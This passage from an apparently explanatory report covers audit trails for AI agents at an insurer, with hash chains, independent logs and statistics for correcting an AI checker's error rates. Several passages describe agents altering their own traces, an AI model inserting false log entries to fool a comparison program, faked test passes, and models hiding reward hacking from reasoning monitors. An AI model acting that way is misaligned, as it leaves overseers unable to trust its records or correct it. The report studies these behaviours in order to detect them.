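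OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an evaluation event for recording checks. The event has to include the name of the measure, such as relevance, and can include a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", an explanation and the identifier of the response. Where possible, software attaches the event to the span of the evaluated operation. The event has no field for the checker's model, the version of its criteria, the evidence it received or the action that followed. If the checker is a language model, its call can have a span with some of this information, but the event has no field pointing to that span.

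TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* notes that the conventions also have no field for a human approval and no way to link an approval to the action it authorised.

| Information | Ojewale and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's model and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict on one output | Only when a filter steps in | Yes |
| Checker's model and prompt | As a separate deployment | On the checker's own span, with no link from the verdict |
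| Evidence the checker received | As a hash or summary | Optional, on the checker's own span |
| Human decision on one output | No event type | No event type |
| Approval of a model, setting or waiver | Yes | No |

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development, and TrueFoundry's *opentelemetry genai semantic conventions* calls them an emerging vocabulary. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no unified format for agents' records. They propose that messages between agents include the sender, the receiver, the evidence cited and a verification status, so that an investigator can find out which agent introduced a claim and which verified it.

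For now, the insurer's best option is probably to combine the two schemes. It could use OpenTelemetry's fields for model calls and verdicts, use the Ojewale framework's entries for approvals, and add its own fields for evidence, criteria and human decisions.

### One claim in four entries

Suppose a customer of the insurer claims for water damage after a pipe bursts. The policy excludes gradual leaks, and the worker drafts a refusal on that ground. However, a plumber's report on page 14 of the 22-page claim file describes a sudden burst.

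| | Entry 1: draft | Entry 2: check | Entry 3: second check | Entry 4: human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 09:14 | 12 March, 09:15 | 12 March, 09:31 | 12 March, 14:02 |
| Item | Letter 58213, version 1 | Letter 58213, version 1 | Letter 58213, version 1 | Letter 58213, version 1 |
| Made by | Worker: model A, version 3.2 | Checker: model B, version 5.0 | Second checker: model C, version 2.1 | Claims handler 27 |
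| Instructions and settings | Drafting prompt 18, settings 4 | Criteria 7, settings 9, flag from score 6 | Criteria 3, settings 2, flag from score 5 | Handling guide 11 |
| Evidence | Policy, file pages 1–22 | Letter, policy, file pages 1–10 | Letter, policy, file pages 1–22 | Letter, policy, file pages 1–22 |
| Earlier verdicts visible | None existed | None existed | No | No, but the queue holds only flagged letters |
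| Result | Refusal | Pass, score 2 | Flag, score 8 | Refusal is wrong; overrides entry 2 |
| Reason | Policy excludes gradual leaks | Letter quotes the exclusion correctly | Page 14 describes a sudden burst | Policy covers burst pipes |
| Time spent | – | – | – | 7 minutes |
| Action | Sent to checker | Drawn for second check (1 in 20) | Letter held and sent to handler | Refusal withdrawn, claim paid |
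| Earlier entries | – | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Approval in force | 61 | 88 | 90 | 47 |

The evidence row shows why the two checkers disagree. The first checker received only ten pages of the file, so it could not have seen the plumber's report, and rewriting its criteria would not help. The investigator can use approval 88 to find who accepted the ten-page limit and the reason they gave, which might be the cost of long inputs.

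Entries refer only to earlier ones because nobody can add a link to an existing entry in an append-only log. To move forwards from entry 1, software searches for later entries that refer to it.

The insurer found this fault because a one-in-twenty draw happened to select the letter. It should next search for every other letter that the first checker passed based on an incomplete file. It can do this only if it logs passes as well as flags.

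### Passes and unchecked cases

A log of only the flags would omit any problems the checker missed, though it would be much shorter, because the insurer's checker raises 6,080 flags a month and gives 93,920 passes. Once the system in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* has flagged an agent, it keeps the auditor's explanation and the records the auditor cited as an incident report. These reports help people study what the auditor caught, but they contain none of its misses. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) has a stricter rule, and proves that in its design each ruling on an agent's proposed action adds exactly one entry to the log, whether or not the ruling is an approval.

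Without a record of the passes, the insurer could not calculate a flag rate. If the number of flags fell from 6,080 to 4,000, the worker might have improved, the checker might have become more lenient, or fewer drafts might have reached the checker. The insurer also could not draw a random sample of passed drafts for people to read, so it could not estimate how many faults the checker misses. If a customer complained about a letter with no entry, nobody could tell whether the checker had passed it or never received it.

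No checker writes an entry for an unchecked draft, so the insurer has to count those drafts from another source, such as the system that posts the letters. If that system sent 100,000 letters and the trail has check entries for 90,000 of them, 10,000 went out unchecked, and comparing identifiers shows which ones.

When a check is skipped on purpose, the trail should record the reason, such as an exempt type of letter or a random draw that did not select the letter. For a random draw, the trail should also record the odds of selection. If the second checker re-reads one in twenty refusals but only one in a hundred payments, the insurer has to use those odds to weight the results before combining them.

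Few AI agents produce output that can be counted independently as easily as posted letters. Wang and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to measure how complete a record is, and that one can hardly be found through observation alone, because the missing part was never recorded. They suggest testing the logging software on trial runs in which a separate system records everything. Some errors are easier to find because they leave contradictions in the trail. The insurer could search for letters that went out before their check finished, or for verdicts that cite criteria nobody had approved yet.

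### Keeping the volume manageable

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. The paper argues that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and that other companies hold some of the data. It gives no figures for the cost.

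The storage an audit trail needs depends on what each entry contains. If each of the insurer's check entries takes 2 kilobytes, 100,000 of them take 200 megabytes a month, a trivial amount. If the insurer copied a 2-megabyte claim file into each entry, it would need 200 gigabytes a month. It can therefore keep an entry for every check, as long as it stores bulky content such as claim files once and refers to it in the entries.

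OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems with large volumes or sensitive data store instructions, inputs and outputs externally, with separate access controls, and put a reference to them in the span. It has not yet standardized how to write the reference. By default, OpenTelemetry records none of this content, so a company that never changes the default will have no record of what its checker read.

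Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs. A hash can confirm that a document is the one the checker received, but it cannot restore a deleted document.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend borrowing sampling and heavier monitoring of greater risks from network security. Some network monitors log only one packet in a thousand. If the insurer kept one check entry in a thousand, it would keep about 94 passes a month, and on average these would include fewer than one of the 800 missed faults. It would also almost never have an entry for a letter that a customer disputes. Sampling is better suited to bulky material such as full transcripts.

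The insurer might set its tiers like this:

| Tier | Examples | Kept for every case | Kept for a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Refusals, very large payments | Entries, evidence and transcripts | – |
| Medium | Ordinary payments | Entries and evidence | Transcripts for 1 in 20 |
| Low | Acknowledgements of a claim | Entries | Evidence and transcripts for 1 in 200 |

It would also keep everything about flagged cases in all three tiers. The random samples are still necessary, because the flagged cases contain none of the checker's misses and someone may have put a type of letter in the wrong tier.

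Organisations can also reduce the computing that checks require. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's outputs, from 23% to about 1%. It ran a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on the small share that the light check flagged. Traffic that passes the light check never reaches the better one, so the audit trail should record those passes too.

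### Retention and access

Apart from any legal minimum, how long the insurer should keep its records depends on how late questions can arise. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises a draft international standard on AI logging. Under the draft, organisations keep logs long term only if they need them for regulatory or legal purposes, and set rules for who may read, write or delete them.

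Different parts of the record can have different retention periods, but a missing part may make the rest useless. If the insurer keeps verdicts for six years but deletes old prompts after six months, an investigator will find a letter that passed "criteria 7" and be unable to read those criteria. Prompt templates and criteria take up little space and normally contain no customer data, so the insurer should keep them for as long as it keeps any verdict that relied on them.

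Companies also have a motive to keep fewer records. Mondaq's *AI In Insurance Claims And Legal Practice* warns insurers that their prompts may become evidence in lawsuits over bad-faith claims handling. An instruction to "find a way to deny coverage", for example, could be powerful evidence of intent. Customers and regulators would want an audit trail to reveal such an instruction. The insurer should therefore set its retention periods in advance and log every deletion, so that nobody can quietly choose what to delete after a complaint arrives.

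Claim files may contain medical and financial details, so access should depend on the task. A handler needs only the cases assigned to them, a manager mostly needs totals, and an investigator needs everything about one disputed claim. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata rather than raw text where possible and making access to the trail itself auditable.

Access rules also protect the independence of the checks. If the second checker can look up entry 2 before it judges the letter, hiding the first verdict from its prompt achieves nothing. The same applies to a handler who is supposed to decide without seeing the AI's verdict.

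Handlers also have a privacy interest. The time they spend on each case helps an investigator spot careless approvals, but a manager could also use it to rank staff by speed, which would encourage more careless approvals. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. The insurer could show managers only team averages and release individual times only when someone investigates a case.

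## How can a reader tell that the record is complete and unaltered?

An investigator can rely on an audit trail only if it has three properties:

- Integrity: nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them.
- Completeness: every event that belongs in the record has an entry.
- Truthfulness: each entry describes what actually happened.

A log can be unaltered and still be incomplete and inaccurate. Suppose the insurer's worker drafts a refusal at 09:14 and, a minute later, emails the claim file to the wrong customer. The software logs the draft but not the email. At 14:02 it logs that a handler read all 22 pages of the file, although the handler opened only the first. Nobody edits the log, so a test for alteration finds nothing wrong, even though the log omits the most serious event of the day and contains a false statement about the review.

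### How hashes reveal a changed entry

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a four-entry log for one letter, with invented four-character hashes (real ones commonly have 64). The last column shows the hashes after someone changes entry 2 from "pass" to "flag" to hide the first checker's mistake and recomputes everything that follows.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Own hash | Own hash after the change |
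|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker drafts refusal | – | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | First checker: pass | 7c1e | b204 | 93fa |
| 3 | Second checker: flag | b204 | 5de8 | c617 |
| 4 | Handler withdraws refusal | 5de8 | e94b | 0d52 |

If the forger changes only entry 2, its new hash is 93fa, but entry 3 still contains b204, so the change is obvious. To hide it, the forger has to put 93fa into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash, and then put the new hash into entry 4. The rewritten log is then consistent, and an investigator can detect the forgery only by comparing its last hash, 0d52, with a copy of the original last hash, e94b, that the forger could not reach. The same copy reveals a deleted final entry, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain is still valid.

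A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes in pairs instead:

1. The software hashes each entry separately, which gives A, B, C and D.
2. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
3. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single hash for the whole log, called the root.

Changing entry 2 changes B, AB and the root. As with the chain, this reveals the alteration only to someone who has a trustworthy copy of the original root.

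The tree lets an investigator check one entry without seeing the others. To check entry 2, they hash it to get B, combine B with A, combine the result with CD, and compare the outcome with the trusted root. For a log of 100,000 entries, they would need at most 17 hashes like A and CD. The insurer could therefore prove to a customer's lawyer that an entry belongs to March's log without disclosing anyone else's claim.

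These methods are much older than AI agents. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* in 1991, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* in 1999.

### Outside timestamps and copies

The insurer could send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour. The service adds the time and signs the result without seeing the claim files. If anyone later changes an entry that the hash covers, the log will no longer match the signed hash.

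A timestamp shows only that the entries existed by a certain time. If the insurer invents an entry at 14:00, dates it 09:15 and has it timestamped at 14:05, the timestamp is genuine even though the entry is false. The insurer could also rewrite anything it logged since the last timestamp, so more frequent timestamps limit how much it can falsify.

A hash shows only that something in the log changed, while an outside copy of the whole log also shows what the original entries contained. The copy costs more to store and puts customers' data in a second place.

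Neither a timestamp nor a copy can reveal an event that nobody logged, or an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

### Independent recording

The software that runs an AI agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness.

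Dai and colleagues also tested what a hash chain adds. They gave one to aider, a coding tool, and then made the tool write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because the logs were already false when aider computed the hashes.

Harnesses can also lose information without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made.

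Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 logs and asked AI and human readers whether anyone had changed them. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

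In a 2026 preprint, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested could alter their own traces. The system being examined should therefore not write the only record or hold the only copy.

Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the harness. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the two logs. Anything found only in the second log had been left out of the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log had been invented or changed.

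This comparison caught all 28 of aider's falsified logs. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules before the logs existed, and the program found 64 of 66 alterations. The search for inventions and changes raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The search for omissions found real gaps in 15 of those logs, all from SWE-agent.

However, the rules must be fitted to each log format. With the exemptions chosen in advance, they raised false alarms on 37 of 115 original logs from an earlier set. Most of these alarms had the same harmless cause, a final tool output that the harness never sends back to the model. After Dai and colleagues added exemptions, one false alarm remained.

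They also tried two kinds of deliberate deception. In one, an AI model that knew the rules tried to insert false passages. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log, because the program checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. After a one-line fix that let each genuine sentence match only once, all 50 new attempts failed.

In the other, a program changed failed test results into passes before they reached the model or the harness's log, so the log of model traffic also contained the false passes. The process log had recorded the test program's own exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change. A second record is therefore most useful at the point where an action takes effect.

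An organisation that controls both logs could alter both. Dai and colleagues compared their log of 708 model calls with the copies stored by the model's provider, and every call matched exactly. An insurer could make the same check if its provider keeps copies and its privacy rules allow it. The experiments covered only five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to claims handling.

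### Comparing the trail with a second source

For posted letters, the insurer's mail system can be the second source. For emails, it can be the mail gateway, the server through which all outgoing messages pass. The insurer should match individual items by identifier and hash:

| Result of the comparison | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Both records have the letter, with the same hash | The letter that went out is the one in the trail |
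| Both have it, with different hashes | Someone changed the letter after the check |
| Only the mail system has it | The trail lost the entry, or the letter went out by another route |
| Only the trail has it | The letter never went out, the entry is false, or the mail system lost its record |

Comparing totals is a quick first test, but totals can match by accident. If the trail omits one letter and contains an entry for another that was never sent, both systems might still report 4,120 letters for the day.

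Sequence numbers reveal some missing entries without a second source. If the trail contains drafts 501, 502 and 504, draft 503 is missing. The insurer's claims system should number each draft before the checker receives it, because if the logging software assigns numbers as it writes, an event it never logs leaves no gap. The claims system should also report the last number of each day, since missing entries at the end leave no gap either.

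Network logs can cover actions that produce neither a letter nor an email, such as an agent uploading a file to a website. If the connection is encrypted, the log may show only when the agent connected, where it connected to and how much data it sent. A reader can use these details to find an upload that is missing from the record, but can't learn from them what the upload contained.

### What makes a claim about an agent checkable

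The right second source depends on what someone wants to prove. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies four things in advance:

1. the policy and its version,
2. the actions and the period it covers,
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes them,
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

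The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check against a log. Zhao's main example is a firm whose agent emails documents and which claims that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, each of these emails must have a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each write a separate record.

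One email that violates the policy contradicts the claim. Support requires evidence that the records include every relevant email and that each one followed the policy. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao works through four invented emails:

| What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|
| All three records agree, and a person approved the grant before sending | Email followed the policy |
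| The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | Email violated the policy, so the claim is false |
| The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| The gateway shows an email that is missing from the agent's signed log, sent from an account that people also use | Undecidable until someone establishes who sent it |

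Auditors of company accounts already use tests like these. Zhao adds three conditions because agents often write the only record of their actions and of the approvals for them. The proofs all rely on the possibility that two versions of March could leave identical records, even though the claim is true in one and false in the other. Anyone who reads only those records has to give the same verdict for both, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

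The first condition is coverage. Suppose the agent sends three approved emails in March and logs them. If it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out, its log would be the same, so that log alone can't support the claim that every email was approved. A gateway log would show the fourth email, provided that no email can bypass the gateway.

The second condition is that the approval covers the action's details. If only the agent records approvals, its log could be the same whether or not a person approved anything. If the server records an approval but not the recipient, the person might have approved an email to someone else. At the insurer, a handler's approval of "a payment" doesn't show that they approved paying this amount to this account.

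The third condition is evidence that the log is complete as well as unaltered. The agent can sign and hash-chain a log that omits the fourth email, and the log will pass every test for alteration. Having an outside party keep the log's hashes doesn't reveal the omission, because the email was never in the log.

A claim is easier to disprove than to support. One unapproved email disproves the claim that every email was approved, as long as the server's log of grants is complete.

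The proofs assume that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of their log but never invent any, and that the independent records are accurate. Assuming that the log never contains invented actions is optimistic, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent entries. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

Zhao argues that requiring a person to approve every action separately may encourage people to trust the system too readily, and that an auditor can still check an approval for a defined batch. Even perfect records would not show what the approver understood.

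The insurer could apply the method to the claim that "AI checks every refusal" by restating it as a claim that a named version of the checker passed every refusal posted in March, under criteria 7, before it went out. The mail system's log shows which refusals the insurer posted and when. The model provider's copies of the calls could confirm that the checks took place. If the insurer can't obtain those copies or another independent record, the most important part of the claim, that the checks took place, rests only on the insurer's word.

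### Two designs from 2026

*A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents an ordinary program, rather than a language model, that checks records of work passed between agents at different organisations. In the paper's example, a doctor opens a case, one agent orders a laboratory test, another returns the result and a third receives the insurance claim. The program hashes each event and each link between events, then combines the hashes into a Merkle root.

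An investigator can recompute the root and compare it with a trusted copy made when the organisations preserved the records. The program then checks whether all required events are present, belong to the same case and occurred in the right order. It rejects a set of records without the doctor's opening entry even if every hash matches. The check detects a missing event only if someone listed it as required, so an unexpected extra action could still go unnoticed. The doctor's entry doesn't show that the doctor approved the later steps.

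Alshammari and Bahsi tested the program on 13 sets of records that they had altered and on two valid ones. It rejected all 13 and accepted both valid sets. This shows that the program detects the faults they designed it for, but not how often such faults occur or how well it would work against a determined attacker.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that seals each agent run with a signature, an outside timestamp and an entry in an append-only Merkle log. The signature ties the record to the holder of a particular key, the timestamp shows that the record existed by a given time, and the log makes it hard to remove the record unnoticed. The software can label a record intact but not trusted, for example when nobody has established who the signer is. The report contains no new experiments, and an earlier evaluation covers an older version of the software.

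By default, the agent keeps working when NovaFabric's recorder has an error, so some of its actions may go unrecorded. The insurer might accept that for acknowledgements of a claim, but hold refusals and large payments until it has confirmation that their entries are stored.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A second log can confirm that a model wrote a particular piece of reasoning, but not that the reasoning explains what the model did. The reasoning is still useful. METR's checkers caught more sandbagging when they could read it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes reading it as an effective way to detect misbehaviour in today's models, but warns that this may be fragile under different training methods.

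Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intent.

Google has since reported a similar effect. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

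Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions increased by 26%. Someone who looked only for admissions of reward hacking would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the decline.

The review *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that Google avoids using its reasoning monitors' verdicts as a training signal. It also reports that the finished model can often defeat such monitoring when motivated to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

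An admission in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one. If the insurer's worker writes that it skipped the plumber's report, a handler should reread the file. If it writes that it read the report, the insurer should look for a record that the worker opened page 14. The insurer should also avoid penalising the model for what it writes in its reasoning if it trains the model further, and should ask its vendor whether the original training penalised it for this.

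## How do human judgments measure and correct an automated checker?

An audit trail can show that the checker passed a letter, but someone has to read the letter to find out whether it should have passed. The insurer's staff can't read all 100,000 drafts a month, so they judge some of them and use these judgments, called labels, to estimate how often the checker is wrong. The calculations usually treat the labels as correct, although human reviewers make mistakes too.

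### From flag rate to fault rate

The insurer's checker flags 80% of the faulty drafts and, by mistake, 3% of the sound ones. Its flag rate is therefore:

flag rate = sensitivity × fault rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fault rate)

| True fault rate | Flag rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 6.1% |
| 13% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 18.4% |

The flag rate is too high when faults are rare and too low when they are common. It also understates improvements. If the worker halved its fault rate from 4% to 2%, the number of flags would fall by only a quarter.

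High agreement with people doesn't rule out this problem. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that gets 96% of cases right can still misstate the overall rate by 4 percentage points in either direction. The insurer's checker gets 96.3% of drafts right. If 4% of drafts are actually faulty, a checker with that accuracy could flag anywhere from 0.3% to 7.7% of all drafts.

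Solving the equation for the fault rate gives the correction:

fault rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer, this is (0.0608 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0308 / 0.77 = 0.04, the true rate.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to AI judges and treats a correct answer, rather than a fault, as the positive case.

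The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how well the checker separates faulty drafts from sound ones. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags both at the same rate. At 0, the flags contain no information and the formula fails because it divides by zero. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the flag rate fell to 2.5%, the corrected fault rate would be −0.6%. The insurer should then conclude that the checker no longer raises false alarms on 3% of sound drafts.

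### The margin of error

The insurer has only estimates of the checker's sensitivity and specificity, and any error in them carries over into the corrected fault rate. With a fault as the positive case, the approximate variance given in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* is:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + f² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − f)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the flag rate, f the corrected fault rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

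- p(1 − p)/n is the uncertainty in the flag rate, which the insurer measures on n drafts. Running the checker on more drafts reduces it.
- f² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ comes from estimating the sensitivity on m₁ faulty drafts. It matters little when faults are rare, because f² is then tiny.
- (1 − f)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ comes from estimating the specificity on m₀ sound drafts. It matters most when nearly all drafts are sound.
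- Dividing by (Se + Sp − 1)² magnifies all three. It multiplies the variance by 1.7 for the insurer's checker, and would multiply it by 25 for a checker with a J of 0.2.

Suppose the insurer's calibration set has 100 faulty and 2,900 sound drafts. The margin is then about ±0.9 percentage points, and the specificity term accounts for about three quarters of the variance. The insurer can estimate the false-alarm rate from 2,900 sound drafts to within about 0.6 points. Across 96,000 sound drafts, that leaves an uncertainty of about 600 flags, or about 15% of the 4,000 real faults.

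### Three ways to use 3,000 labels

At five minutes each, 3,000 labels take 250 hours. The insurer could use them in several ways:

| Use of the labels | Faulty drafts among the 3,000 | 95% margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct the flag rate, using 100 known faults and 2,900 sound drafts | 100 | ±0.9 points |
| Label a simple random sample and count the faults | about 120 | ±0.7 points |
| Label 1,000 flagged and 2,000 passed drafts, and weight the results | about 543 | ±0.4 points |

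In the weighted sample, reviewers would find about 526 faults among the 1,000 flagged drafts and 17 among the 2,000 passed ones. Flagged drafts make up 6.08% of all drafts and passed drafts 93.92%, so the estimated fault rate is 0.0608 × 52.6% + 0.9392 × 0.85% = 4.0%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 18%.

The simple random sample is less precise because it contains only about 180 flagged drafts. About half of the flagged drafts are faulty, so labeling one resolves more uncertainty than labeling a passed draft, which is almost always sound. A random sample can also contain too many or too few flagged drafts by chance. The weighted sample avoids this because the insurer knows exactly how many drafts the checker flagged.

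Correcting the flag rate does worst, even though it uses the checker's verdicts on all 100,000 drafts. It uses the labels to measure the checker's accuracy and then infers the fault rate indirectly, which magnifies the errors in that measurement. A simple random sample would need about 8,300 drafts to match the weighted sample.

If the insurer's claims handlers already read every flagged draft as part of their work, the insurer could use all 3,000 labels on passed drafts. That would reduce the margin further, to about ±0.3 points. This works only if the handlers judge the flagged drafts as carefully as the reviewers judge the passed ones.

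### Why reviewing flags cannot reveal misses

Reviewing only the drafts that the checker flagged, as many organisations would find natural, cannot show how many faults it missed. If the insurer's staff read all 6,080 flagged drafts, they would find the same 3,200 faults whether the checker had missed 800 others or 8,000. Its sensitivity would appear to be 100%, because their records would include only faults it had caught.

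*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* calls this verification bias and shows how to calculate what can be concluded from the labels alone. In the insurer's case, the fault rate is at least 3.2%, because people have confirmed faults in that share of drafts. It could be as high as 97.1%, because nobody has read the passed drafts. Reading a random sample of the passed drafts narrows this range far more than any further work on the flagged drafts.

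The 2,000 passed drafts in the weighted sample contain about 17 faults. This implies that the checker misses between roughly 420 and 1,180 faults a month, and that its sensitivity is between 73% and 88%. The insurer would therefore know its fault rate quite well but have only a rough estimate of the checker's sensitivity.

### Using the checker's score to choose cases

Many checkers report a score or a level of confidence as well as a verdict, and the insurer can sample from each range of scores separately. This works if fault rates differ between the ranges, even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities, because the insurer gets the actual rates from the human labels.

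*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tests this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. The models' stated confidence was often far too high. Even so, sampling by confidence estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy of 80.5% with almost no bias.

How the labels were divided among the confidence groups mattered more than the grouping itself. With 200 labels, dividing them in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Dividing them equally gave an error of 4.6 points, because most answers were in one group and the small groups used up most of the labels. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping with equal shares was worse than not grouping.

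Proportional shares are a safe default but not always the best choice. The insurer's weighted sample takes a third of its labels from the 6% of drafts that the checker flagged. Its margin is ±0.4 points, compared with about ±0.5 under proportional shares. The ideal share would be about a quarter, but using it would hardly change the margin.

### When correcting the flag rate saves labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for dividing calibration labels between the two types of case. It starts with a small pilot, for example ten correct and ten incorrect answers, to get rough error rates. It then gives more labels to the type that adds more uncertainty. In the insurer's terms, the rule is:

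faulty drafts / sound drafts = (flag rate / pass rate) × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate)

For the insurer, this ratio is about 0.17, or 430 faulty and 2,570 sound drafts. This split narrows the margin only slightly, from ±0.90 to ±0.87 points. Reviewers would have to read about 10,750 randomly chosen drafts to find 430 faulty ones, which defeats the purpose of labeling only 3,000.

The paper's own example is more encouraging, because about 200 labels, split equally between correct and incorrect answers, are enough for a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Allocating the labels by the paper's method instead narrows it further. The judge in this example recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and accepts 30% of all answers. This case is favourable because the corrected share of correct answers is zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. On real votes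 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, but they contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

The paper also works out when correcting a judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same labels to count correct answers directly. If half of all cases are faulty, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both for correction to be more precise. With the insurer's fault rate of 4%, it would need about 97% on both. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

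*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* makes the same comparison with newer models. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, which gives 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct audit of a random sample. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, none did.

The largest saving in labels came from using GPT-5.5 to judge the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where a direct audit would have needed 1.45 times as many. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answers most questions correctly, so a judge can accept nearly everything and still look accurate.

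The calculation behind these results favors the judges because it assumes that the right mix of correct and incorrect answers is available for calibration, and leaves out the cost of finding it. It also compares the judges with a simple random audit, which a well-designed weighted sample can beat. When the paper adds the cost of running the judge, each of the six successful pairs saves money only if a human label costs more than a threshold that ranges from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

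By the same formula, the insurer's checker would need about 40% more labels than a direct audit. The correction is still useful between audits. Suppose the insurer calibrates its checker in March, when 4% of drafts are faulty, and the fault rate rises to 8% in April. The flag rate rises to 9.16%, and the correction recovers the 8% fault rate without new labels: (0.0916 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.77 = 0.08.

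The weighted sample from March would mislead the insurer here. In that sample, 52.6% of flagged drafts and 0.85% of passed drafts were faulty, but both shares rise when faults become more common. Applying the March shares to April's flags gives a fault rate of only 5.6%. The insurer should therefore use weighted samples when it has new labels, and use the correction to track changes between samples as long as the checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

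### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many AI verdicts. It takes the checker's flag rate for all drafts and adds a correction from a random sample, which is the rate at which people find faults minus the rate at which the checker flags them. If people find faults in 4.00% of the sample and the checker flags 6.08% of it, the correction is −2.08 percentage points. If the checker also flags 6.08% of all drafts, the estimated fault rate is 6.08% − 2.08% = 4.00%.

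A later version, called PPI++, decides how much weight to give the AI verdicts:

fault rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate for all drafts − flag rate in the sample)

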